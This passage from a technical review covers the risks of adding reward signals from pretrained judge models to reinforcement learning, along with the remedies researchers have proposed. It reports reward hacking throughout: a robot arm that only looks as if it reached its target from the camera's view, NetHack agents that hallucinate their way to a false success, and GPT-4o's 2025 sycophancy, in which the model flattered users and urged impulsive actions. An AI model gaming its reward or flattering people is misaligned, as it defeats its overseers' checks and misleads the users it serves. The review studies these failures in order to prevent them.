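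The same weakness appeared during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. They tended to repeat the most easily rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of attempting ones that required precise timing. In Minigrid, a grid world in which the agent has to visit objects in a set order, many rewards came before the agent reached its target. The judges also missed many real successes there, probably because the game's plain shapes look nothing like CLIP's training images.

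False rewards did further harm because these judges rewarded the instructions one at a time, in order. Each judge rewarded an instruction until the total reached a cap of 2.0, then moved on to the next. An agent could therefore use up the reward for fetching a key without fetching it, and would then get no reward from the judge for actually doing so.

The main comparison covers all three games. Its score combines the success rates for individual instructions and favours steady progress on many of them over mastery of a few. The novelty bonus is DEIR, which the researchers chose as a stronger baseline than RND. Every agent used PPO.

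| Rewards added to the environment reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Single-frame judge | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Multi-frame judge | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Single-frame judge and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Multi-frame judge and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Neither judge improved on the environment reward alone in any of the games. In Minigrid, adding the single-frame judge halved the score. It also removed most of the benefit of the novelty bonus, lowering the score with the bonus from 55.5 to 17.3. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge are too small to mean much.

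Du and colleagues' ELLM agents, by contrast, did better in Crafter than agents trained with any of three novelty bonuses, but their judge compared text with text. The multi-frame judge had to match text with images from the original version of the game. It also used a fixed list of instructions for mining a diamond, whereas ELLM's language model suggested new goals as the situation changed.

The researchers acknowledge that the fixed list held agents back in Crafter, for example because it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Some of the drop from 16.8 to 10.8 may therefore come from poor instructions rather than false positives. This weakens the paper's claim that a judge can mislead an agent even if 98% of its rewards on held-out recordings are correct, because only the Crafter judges were that precise. In Minigrid, about 27% to 30% of the rewards on held-out recordings were false,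 so the poor results there are less surprising. The general concern is still valid, because recordings of experts contain few of the failures that a half-trained agent produces.

### Paying once, and only for a confident match

The paper's remedy, called BiMI, accepts more missed rewards in exchange for fewer false ones. It changes how the program converts the judge's score into a reward and leaves the judge as it is:

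1. The researchers collect clips that really do match their instructions and record the judge's scores. They use these to set a threshold, chosen so that at least 90% of genuine matches should pass.
2. During training, a score below the threshold earns nothing. The first score above it earns a single reward of up to 1, and the judge moves on to the next instruction.
3. The program subtracts the frequency with which the judge has recently detected that instruction, measured as a share of all steps in the previous round of training. If the result is negative, the reward is zero.

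Suppose the judge detects "climb the ladder" in 60% of all steps. Most of those detections are probably wrong, since an agent does not spend most of its time completing the same climb. The reward for that instruction falls to 0.4, while an instruction detected in 1% of steps still has a reward of 0.99.

Giving the reward only once accounted for most of the gain in Minigrid, raising the single-frame judge's score from 12.4 to 31.2. Subtracting the frequency raised it further to 37.5. In Crafter, the subtraction lowered the score from 10.7 to 7.95. Agents there have to drink water repeatedly to survive, so the formula can penalise an instruction that comes up often for good reason.

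The paper reports average improvements over the three games of 67% for the single-frame judge and 22% for the multi-frame judge. Both figures compare the corrected judge with its unmodified version, which is a weak baseline because the unmodified judges did worse than no judge at all. A better test is whether the corrected judge adds anything to a novelty bonus, which is simpler and needs no expert recordings.

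| Rewards added to the environment reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Novelty bonus and single-frame judge with BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Novelty bonus and multi-frame judge with BiMI | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The gain is clear in Montezuma's Revenge, at 53% and 60%, and agents also got better at getting the key in the first room. In Minigrid, the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. In Crafter, agents did much better without either judge, whether they had the novelty bonus or only the environment reward. The remedy removes most of the harm in Minigrid but gives a clear advantage in only one of the three games.

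The researchers also caution that false positives may do less harm in other settings than in their tasks, which were long and had extremely sparse rewards. Elsewhere, a reward for a partly correct attempt may help the agent explore.

### Correcting the judge during training

BiMI discards doubtful scores, whereas Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, tried to make the scores more accurate while the agent was learning. They trained a simulated robot arm on ten Meta-World tasks with a sparse environment reward. They used LIV, a model similar to CLIP but designed for robot control, to score every step, and added this similarity score to the environment reward with a weight of 0.05.

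Agents trained with the environment reward alone succeeded in 37% of final tests on average. Adding LIV's raw score reduced this to 28%. Success fell most on the door-opening task, from 50% to 0%. The arm moved to where it would have been after opening the door, without ever touching the handle. The image then resembled the goal in the arm's position, which was enough to raise the score. The agent never opened the door during training, so the environment reward stayed at zero and could not correct the mistake. On a window task, the gripper similarly approached the window but did not touch the handle.

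The method that Fu and colleagues developed, FuRL, has two parts. One adjusts the judge by adding a small network to each of its two embeddings, for images and for text, and leaving the large model unchanged. Training the small networks uses pairs of images whose correct order is known. An image from a successful attempt should score higher than one from a failed attempt, and a later image from a successful attempt should score higher than an earlier one. The penalty for each pair is

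max(0, score of worse image − score of better image + δ)

The penalty is zero once the better image scores higher than the worse one by at least the margin δ. If δ is 0.1 and the worse image scores 0.6 against 0.5 for the better one, the penalty is 0.2, and training moves the two scores towards the right order. The reliable environment reward determines which attempts count as successful, so training gradually corrects the foundation model's unreliable scores.

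This correction needs successful attempts, which an agent stuck beside the door never produces. FuRL's other part is meant to free the agent by adding a second one that learns from the environment reward alone. The two agents take turns controlling the arm within an episode, switching after a random number of steps, and both learn from all the experience they collect. The second agent isn't rewarded for staying where the judge's score is high, so it can move the arm somewhere new before handing back control. Until the first success, the method can also rank failed attempts by how closely their images resemble a picture of the goal.

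With both score correction and turn-taking, average success rose to 76%, or 70% without the goal picture. Turn-taking with uncorrected scores gave 54%, so the correction accounted for much of the improvement. Without turn-taking, agents failed completely at pressing a button and opening a door. When the goal moved to a new position in each episode, FuRL's lead was smaller, with 64.6% success compared with 49.8% for the environment reward alone.

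Only part of the gains comes from what the judge learned in pretraining. A version of FuRL without LIV's pretrained embeddings did worse than the full method but still better than the environment reward alone. Fu and colleagues did not compare FuRL with a novelty bonus, so it is unclear whether other ways of getting the arm to move could achieve as much. The harm from a raw judge also varied with the model. Ordinary CLIP led to 38% success, about the same as no judge, and FuRL raised this to 70%. No method solved the two tasks that require the arm to grasp an object and then move it to a target, so finding a first success on longer tasks remained difficult even with a corrected judge.

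### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

CLIP and LIV can only measure similarity, but a vision-language model that answers questions might recognise that an arm beside a door has not opened it. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They showed the model frames from an attempt and asked whether the robot had completed the task. The model's answer, 1 or 0, replaced the environment reward.

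In one task, the robot had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward from the judge rose steadily during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The judge often reported success too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the nut.

The judge's error rates help explain this. On clips cut from three expert demonstrations, it labelled 5.3% of the clips where the task was unfinished as successes, but only 0.6% of the clips where the nut was in place. An agent could therefore expect more reward for leaving the task unfinished than for completing it. Both false and missed rewards contributed to this failure. Missed rewards are more harmful when the judge replaces the environment reward, because the agent then receives nothing for a success that the judge overlooks.

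The remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the judge. People first record a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten for a physical robot, and label whether the task is finished at each moment. Demo2Reward cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and stop at successive points. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current instruction, the judge's error rates with that instruction, and five clips that the judge got wrong. It then writes a new instruction, which Demo2Reward keeps if the judge does better with it. This step is repeated 100 times. Demo2Reward runs the search ten times from different starting points and chooses the best result.

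The program rates each instruction by this formula:

share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

With these weights, one additional percentage point of false positives lowers the score as much as missing every success. But an instruction that always produces the answer 0 scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers after finding such an instruction, so the program repeats the search.

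The table gives the error rates before and after the search for four simulated tasks.

| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded | Finished clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a can in a container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Fitting a square nut onto a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

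The square nut is the most informative case. The new instruction cut the judge's false positive rate from only 1.4% to zero, but the judge then recognised one success in 15 instead of one in three. Robots trained with the new instruction still did better. They had started from policies that imitated the demonstrations, so they probably succeeded often enough that even a judge that missed most successes rewarded them occasionally. With the stick, the judge had made no false positive errors on the demonstrations under the old instruction, so any improvement there must have come from something else, most likely from the judge starting to recognise successes.

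On four Meta-World tasks, the new instructions raised success by up to 40%, and on one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the robots did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Robots trained with RoboReward, a judge specialised for robotics, achieved no meaningful success. On a physical robot putting a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original question and matched the result of training on a hand-written measure of success. That result is an average of only three runs.

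Many of the new instructions describe success more precisely. The one for the can tells the judge to answer 1 only if the can sits firmly in a compartment and the gripper has let go of it and stopped moving. Others are strange, such as one that refers to a blue stick as red. Two alternative instructions for closing a box require the box to be lifted off the table, which is not part of the task. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such descriptions match the way the model perceives the scene. Robots trained with the alternatives reached similar success rates. But a condition that fits three demonstrations by coincidence could reward the wrong behaviour once the robot does something the demonstrations did not include.

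The main weakness of the 0% false positive rates is that all the unfinished clips came from demonstrations that went on to succeed. None showed a robot dropping the nut beside the peg or knocking the can over, so the search could not correct the judge's response to such failures. The researchers warn that an instruction may stop working if the camera or the lighting changes.

A larger model did not solve the problem. On two tasks, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did no better than the smaller one, or did worse, and asking the judge to explain its answer also made the results worse. Both versions are small compared with the leading commercial models, which may err less often, though GPT-5 made mistakes in the test by Tan and colleagues.

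### Looking right from the camera's position

Even a judge that interprets the task correctly can give wrong ratings if the image lacks the necessary information. A 2025 Stanford University student project examined this with a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to a red target. The judge was Gemma 3, an open vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, which rated how close the gripper was to the target. As in the previous experiments, its ratings replaced the environment reward.

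The students first checked the ratings without training an agent. When they moved the gripper sideways or up and down as seen by the camera, the ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with its closeness to the target. When they moved it towards or away from the camera, the correlation was −0.2, so the ratings contained almost no useful information about depth. A gripper hovering well in front of the target covers it in the image and can appear to touch it.

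The agent learned to exploit this. In more than 80% of 100 tests, the gripper ended up in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight through the target, but it reached the target in only 7%. People make the same mistake when they judge from video. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, human evaluators rewarded a simulated robot that held its gripper between the camera and an object, which made it appear to have grasped the object.

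To fix this, the students trained with two cameras, one in front and one to the side, each supplying images for half of the simulated robots. The gripper can look correctly placed from the front anywhere along one line, and from the side anywhere along another. These lines cross at the target, so a policy rated from both views can no longer earn a high rating by stopping short. The success rate rose from 7% to 41%. Success required ending within 0.05 units of the target, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12. The students tested only one task, and each training run took about 35 hours, which left little time to repeat runs. The fix also depends on knowing in advance which errors the judge makes. A second camera corrects depth errors, but it would not help with a judge that ignores the word "not" or the order of two instructions.

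## When the added reward outweighs the task

A judge that reads every image correctly can still mislead an agent. Its scores may each be sensible but add up to more than the reward for finishing the task, or they may interact with the environment reward in unintended ways. Potential-based shaping prevents the first problem, but many methods add the judge's score directly, multiplied by a weight λ. With those methods, the size of λ can determine whether the agent finishes the task.

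### How large a weight is too large

Consider again the agent that is one step from a goal worth 1 and receives a score of 0.2 for every step it waits there. With a weight of λ on the score, waiting for ever earns

0.2λ + γ × 0.2λ + γ² × 0.2λ + … = 0.2λ / (1 − γ)

Finishing at once earns 1. The two are equal at the critical weight

λ* = (1 − γ) / 0.2

By delaying one step, the agent gains 0.2λ but loses a fraction 1 − γ of the goal reward. If one delay is worthwhile, so is the next, because the agent faces the same choice again. As λ rises past the critical weight, the best policy therefore switches abruptly from finishing at once to never finishing.

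| Discount factor γ | Critical weight if the judge's score is 0.2 | Critical weight if the score is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |

At γ = 0.9, a weight of λ = 0.1 is well below the critical value. If someone later raises γ to 0.99, perhaps because a new task takes longer, the same weight is twice the critical value. At γ = 1 the critical weight is zero, so any positive weight makes it worthwhile for the agent to stall until just before the time limit. The last column shows that the weight also has to be smaller when the judge gives a higher score to a state next to the goal, even though a good judge should score that state highly.

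The critical weight also depends on the agent's skill. If only one in four attempts at the last step succeeds, and a failure ends the episode, an attempt is worth 0.25 on average, and the critical weight falls to a quarter of what it would be if every attempt succeeded. With a score of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.0125. The weight therefore has to be smallest when the agent is least skilled, which is also when it most needs guidance.

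Experiments confirm that a weight that works in one task can do harm in another. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on Atari games with RND, the novelty bonus, using the single weight that worked best across games. The bonus helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, but agents did much better without it in James Bond. Chen and colleagues think the bonus distracts agents in games where points are easy to find. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on a score from a video model. The best weight was 0.01 for a robot learning to run and 0.5 for one learning to sit on a movable chair.

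A designer can also reduce the reward for repetition, as Motif does for repeated NetHack messages. With the settings its researchers used, the second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so the total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this reduction, agents got stuck in endless loops. The language model's reward favoured using armour and weapons, and the agents kept trying to do so although their version of the game had no action for it.

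### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Motif's hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives in one branch of the NetHack dungeon, below the fifth level. When Klissarov and colleagues watched the agents that had reached 30% success with both rewards, they found that the agents almost never left the first level. Instead, they had learned the following routine:

1. The agent survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
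2. It kills the mould and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. The game now displays monsters as characters from other parts of the dungeon.
3. It finds another monster and does not attack it, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If the agent survives, the monster's appearance keeps changing. Once it looks like the oracle, the environment records a success, because it checks only whether a character near the agent appears to be the oracle.

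Neither reward alone produced this routine. Agents with only the environment reward made no meaningful progress and never discovered it. Agents with only Motif's reward played much as a person would, exploring and staying alive. They also killed the pet that accompanies the player in only 33.4% of episodes, though this figure varied widely between runs. Agents trained on the game score killed it in 99.4% of episodes, because doing so earns points.

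Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*. Two rewards lead to aligned behaviour when an agent optimises them separately, but to misaligned behaviour when it optimises them together. In their explanation, Motif's reward gave the agent new abilities, such as surviving for thousands of turns, and the agent used these abilities to exploit the environment reward.

The term makes the environment reward sound slightly better than it was. Its success check was faulty from the start, but the agents trained on that reward alone were too weak to exploit the fault. This makes the case more worrying for a designer, because a success check that has never caused trouble may fail once an added reward makes agents more capable.

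The added reward did not outweigh the task here the way it does for the waiting agent. The researchers multiplied the environment reward of 50 by 10, so finding the oracle was worth 500. They scaled the message rewards to a standard deviation of 1, then multiplied them by 0.1. Neither a smaller λ nor potential-based shaping would have fixed the success check. Such shaping preserves whatever policy earns the most environment reward, even if that policy hallucinates.

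Correcting the check did solve the problem. In a modified task, success counted only if the agent stood beside the oracle and was not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded, though less often. Rewording the instructions to the language model also got rid of the trick, even though the meaning stayed almost the same. For example, the new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked for a comment on uncertainty. Agents trained with the new preferences went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle, but nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which of them would lead to hallucination. When the task was to maximise the game score, the same rewording made no significant difference.

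### The runner that holds its pose

A judge that scores single images can also reward a robot more for holding a pose than for moving. Running is a repeating sequence of poses, and some look more like running than others. Suppose that an image of a robot in full stride has a similarity of 0.30 to the sentence "a humanoid robot running", and an image taken as its legs pass each other has a similarity of 0.20. A robot that alternates between these poses as it runs averages 0.25 per image, so it would earn more by freezing in full stride and getting 0.30 for every image.

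Both scores are reasonable because a photograph of a full stride shows running more clearly, so a more accurate judge of single images would not help. Luo and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of image-based rewards in tasks that require rhythmic movement.

The running task in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, rewards the robot for maintaining a speed of 5 metres per second. Agents trained on that reward alone had an average return of 648 out of a possible 1,000. Adding a CLIP similarity score, following the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, reduced the average to 15. The score also lowered performance on stairs and slopes, but it helped with standing and balancing, which require the robot to hold a pose.

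The static-pose problem does not explain all of these results. Sitting down also ends in a pose, yet the CLIP score lowered the return for sitting on a fixed chair from 822 to 294. This test also used a rebuilt version of the method, in which a small network learned to predict CLIP's scores, so errors in those predictions may have caused some of the harm.

If the added reward were potential-based, a frozen robot would receive no positive reward for holding its pose, because its score would not be rising. But the robot would also have no lasting incentive to look like a runner, which is a drawback if the designer wants a natural gait and the environment reward measures only speed.

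### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

An added reward can also disturb the balance between existing rewards, as happened to ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. On 25 April it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

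The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Because this reward was learned from users and did not come from a general pretrained model acting as a judge, the case provides no evidence about how well such judges score. It is still relevant because OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also believes that the user ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

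Adding a new reward term can weaken an existing signal even if that signal's weight stays the same. For example, if the primary signal has a weight of 1 and all other signals together have a weight of 0.5, the primary signal makes up two-thirds of the total. Adding a term with a weight of 0.5 reduces its share to half. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the combined model's results on standard tests also looked good. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased its users too much. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the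 company released the update because the other results were positive. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the ratings reward, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

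### A term that fades as behaviour improves

If an added reward is useful early in training and harmful later, one remedy is to let it shrink. Luo and colleagues' method, MVR, does this by comparing the agent's current behaviour with its best behaviour so far. It works as follows:

1. The program turns one episode in nine into a video, filmed from one of four camera positions chosen at random.
2. ViCLIP, a model similar to CLIP that matches videos with text, scores clips of 64 frames against a description of the task.
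3. A small network f learns to score the robot's physical state, such as its joint angles. Training adjusts f so that when ViCLIP prefers one clip to another, the states in that clip also have a higher average score.
4. The program keeps the ten highest-scoring stretches of behaviour as a reference set.
5. The agent trains on the task reward plus a term that compares its current state s with states s' from the reference set:

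R'(s) = R(s) + w × average of ln σ(f(s) − f(s'))

Here w is the weight and σ is the sigmoid function. The term is a penalty that shrinks as the agent's states score closer to the reference states. The logarithm is −1.31 if s scores 1 point lower than a reference state and −0.69 if the scores are equal.

Using video addresses the static-pose problem. The robot could still try to hold the state f scores highest, but a video of a motionless robot doesn't look much like running, so the next update of f should lower that state's score.

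As the agent's behaviour comes to match the reference set, the term approaches −0.69w under Luo and colleagues' formula, although they write that it approaches zero. Like any constant penalty, this slightly increases the agent's incentive to end an episode early, for example by falling over. The term's influence also fades only partly, because a state that matches the reference set still earns more if its score rises further.

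In practice, the term did shrink. On the movable-chair task, its average size over the last 100 steps of successful episodes was about 23% of its size early in training. Under the formula, it could shrink this much only if the robot's final states scored higher on average than the reference set.

Luo and colleagues tested MVR on 19 tasks, nine of them from HumanoidBench. The table gives average returns over three training runs for each of these nine tasks.

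| Task | Task reward alone | Task reward and CLIP score | MVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 511 | 535 | 927 |
| Running | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 |
| Slopes | 515 | 163 | 735 |
| Standing | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Sitting, fixed chair | 822 | 294 | 861 |
| Sitting, movable chair | 512 | 323 | 757 |
| Balancing, fixed pivot | 257 | 654 | 300 |
| Balancing, moving pivot | 92 | 107 | 96 |

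Agents trained with MVR passed the benchmark's success threshold on six of the nine tasks, while agents trained on the task reward alone passed it on one. On the other ten tasks, which came from the robot-arm set Meta-World, MVR's average success rate was 54%, compared with 44% for the task reward alone and 47% with the CLIP score.

The paper acknowledges that MVR did worse than the task reward on four of the 19 tasks, although its tables show a lower average on only two, climbing stairs and pushing a block backwards. Results on individual Meta-World tasks varied so much between the five runs that many of the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the best of three weights for each task, which gives MVR an advantage over a baseline that has no weight to tune.

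The comparison with the reference set appears useful in itself. When Luo and colleagues added the score f directly, agents did worse on three of the four tasks tested. The visual term also depends heavily on the task reward, since agents trained on the visual term alone had returns below 10 on all four tasks.

MVR therefore assumes access to the true reward at every step, and its main tests used a detailed reward rather than a sparse one. In an additional test on Meta-World, the researchers replaced the detailed reward with a simple success signal and kept the visual term. The average success rate was 51%, still above the 44% for the detailed reward alone. Compared with MVR using the detailed reward, success at hammering rose from 20% to 90%, but success at pushing a block backwards fell from 50% to zero. The researchers did not train agents on the success signal alone, so this test does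 not show how much MVR adds to a sparse reward.

### Making the task reward a constraint

MVR still needs someone to choose w for each task. Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, adjusts the balance automatically. The agent maximises the sum of the environment reward and the added reward on the condition that its environment return equals the highest possible, so it must not give up environment reward in exchange for the added one.

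Nobody knows the highest possible return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy to estimate it. The *task policy* learns from the environment reward alone, while the *mixed policy* learns from

(1 + α) × environment reward + added reward

The number α starts small. It rises during training if the mixed policy earns less environment reward than the task policy, which makes the environment reward count for more. It falls, though never below zero, if the mixed policy earns more. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from what the other collects. The program switches between them when the policy it is training stops improving.

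In the waiting agent example with γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 is twice the critical weight. Waiting earns 0.02 per step, or 2 in total, while finishing earns 1 + α. At α = 0, the mixed policy waits and its environment return is zero. If the task policy has learned to finish, its return is 1, so α rises after each comparison. Once α exceeds 1, finishing earns more than waiting, so EIPO reaches a safe balance without anyone having to calculate the critical weight.

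This works only if the task policy sometimes finishes the task. With a sparse reward and no successes, both policies have an environment return of zero, so α does not change. Only the added reward then guides the mixed policy, as it would with a fixed weight. If the mixed policy reaches the goal, the task policy can learn from that success, because the two share experience.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with RND on 61 Atari games. They report that it consistently matched the better of two alternatives, training with the RND bonus and training without it. This was true in both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, for example, and in some games EIPO did better than either alternative.

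Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, changed the condition. Their method, HEPO, compares the mixed policy with a policy trained only on the added reward, called the heuristic policy. If J stands for the environment return and H for the return from the added reward, HEPO solves

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π is the mixed policy and π_H the heuristic policy. Each round of training has four steps:

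1. Each policy collects half of the round's episodes.
2. The mixed policy learns from all the episodes, using (1 + α) times the environment reward plus the added reward.
3. The heuristic policy learns from the same episodes, using only the added reward.
4. The program compares the environment returns of the two policies. It raises α if the mixed policy did worse and lowers α if it did better.

Lee and colleagues chose this comparison because a policy trained on a good added reward is harder to beat than one trained only on a sparse reward, which is often useless. They also criticise the emphasis on policy invariance, because in their experiments methods that guarantee it often did worse than training on the added reward alone.

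However, HEPO's condition is weaker than EIPO's when the added reward makes waiting attractive. The heuristic policy then also learns to wait, and its environment return is zero. A mixed policy that waits forever satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π_H), so α does not rise and nothing pushes the agent to finish. HEPO can make an agent at least as good at the task as the added reward alone would, but this offers little protection when that reward trains the agent not to finish.

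The added rewards in the HEPO experiments were mostly good. On 29 simulated robot tasks whose benchmarks came with carefully designed rewards, HEPO outperformed PPO trained on those rewards. The researchers also asked non-experts to write reward functions. PPO often failed when trained on these, while HEPO could match the performance achieved with experts' rewards.

Both methods assume that the true reward is available throughout training and varies enough to show which of the two policies is better. Neither paper used a judge model, whose false positives persist and can reward behaviour that is far from success. By contrast, a novelty bonus fades as the agent explores, and an expert's reward function is usually close to the task.

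### Testing candidate rewards on copies of the agent

A designer may have several possible rewards and no idea which one to use. Language models make this common, since they can write many reward functions in a few minutes. In Eureka, each candidate gets a full training run from scratch. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, compare candidates on the agent that is already in training, because a reward that helps a beginner may hold back an agent that has nearly mastered the task. Their method works in four steps:

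1. At a few points during training, the program copies the agent, including everything its learning algorithm has stored.
2. Each copy trains for a short time on one of the candidate rewards.
3. The program scores every copy on the same measure of success and records which reward won, and by how much. It repeats the comparison to see whether the result is stable.
4. If one reward wins consistently, the agent trains on it throughout. If one reward wins early and another wins later, the agent starts with the first and switches to the second. If the results are unclear, the agent does not switch.

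The extra computation grows with the number of tests, the number of candidates and the length of each trial. For example, five tests of three candidates each, with 20 updates per copy, add 300 updates to normal training.

The main experiment compared three candidate rewards for a simulated robot arm opening a cabinet. One was a detailed reward meant to get learning started, another followed the task closely, and the third was an alternative for later in training. In early tests, the detailed reward won or the results were unstable. A reward that followed the task won reliably only in later tests, presumably because a weak agent rarely reaches the states where the rewards differ. Testing the candidates only once, at the start, would therefore have been misleading.

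The table gives average success scores over eight training runs.

| Training schedule | Highest score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task-based reward throughout, with extra training equal to the cost of testing | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Detailed reward first, then a switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| The same with a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

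Extra training accounts for most of the improvement in the highest score, from 0.215 to 0.339 out of 0.389. It does not explain the better final score, which suggests that switching helped agents keep what they had learned. Even so, under the best schedule, the score fell by more than half from its peak by the end of training. The length of the warm-up also mattered a lot.

The researchers tried to make the switch less abrupt with potential-based shaping, using the agent's earlier value estimates as the potential. The final score was 0.036, compared with 0.163 for an abrupt switch. According to the paper, this kind of shaping helps only if the earlier estimates are good enough.

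Results with rewards written by language models depended on the set of candidates. A short warm-up raised the highest score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. To check that the chosen schedules had not done well by chance, Wu and colleagues selected schedules on some training runs and tested them on five new ones. The first set reached 0.800. For the second, the paper gives 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another, so it is unclear whether this selection method helped.

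RHyVE needs less access to the true reward than the other remedies do, because the agent never has to train on it. But the program must be able to measure success at each test. If a judge model measures success, its false positives can affect which reward is chosen. The agent must also be able to make some progress on the task. When the robot arm was trained to stack cubes, every schedule failed, and the tests had no successes to compare.

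## Step-by-step judges in the training of language models

When the agent is a language model, a program can often check the result, for example by running a unit test or comparing the final answer with a key. A reward for the final result alone is an *outcome reward*, and it is as sparse as a single point for opening a door. To guide the model along the way, developers add scores from a *process reward model*, which rates the individual steps of a solution or of an agent's run. These scores can help or mislead a language model in much the same way as foundation-model rewards can help or mislead a robot arm. The usual training algorithm adds another complication.

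### Comparing attempts within a group

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the program works out an *advantage* for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem four times and only the first attempt is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The first attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. Training then makes every word of the first attempt more likely and every word of the others less likely.

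GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that GRPO still produces a kind of step score. If several attempts share an opening and then diverge, the net effect of training on the opening depends on their average result. This reduces the need for a separate judge, but it doesn't help when every attempt in the group fails, because all the rewards are then equal, all the advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.

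Step scores can fill that gap. Developers can add them to the outcome reward before computing the advantage. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) computes the outcome advantage first and then adds a weighted score to each step. A third option is to calculate a separate return for each step and compare steps instead of whole attempts.

### A judge with a ladder of milestones

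Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) took the third option in *World Potential Model*. Process reward models usually need training on labelled steps, and the researchers used two text-based simulations to test whether an ordinary pretrained model could do the job without that training. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores such as cleaning or heating an object and putting it somewhere. ScienceWorld has 30 types of school science task, on topics such as changes of state and electrical conductivity.

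The researchers first tested seven open models as judges. In one test, the judge read two unfinished runs of the same task and decided which had made more progress. The models were right 92.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This test left out ALFWorld pairs with similar progress and ScienceWorld pairs with equal scores, so the figure covers the clearer cases. In the other test, the judge decided how far a single run had progressed through a series of milestones. The average accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 20% for guessing in ALFWorld and 15% in ScienceWorld.

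A language model builds the ladder once for each task, using the task description and one successful expert run. It writes four to ten intermediate milestones and gives each a progress value. In one example, locating a cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and reaching the sink with it 0.40. The milestones describe situations rather than actions, so the judge can also match them to runs that took a different route from the expert's. The potential, Φ, is the value of the highest milestone reached.

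Zhao and colleagues then trained three small language models as agents using GRPO, both with the outcome reward alone and with the potentials added. The judge was Qwen3-VL-32B, used without further training. The table gives success rates on tasks held out from training, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
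|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
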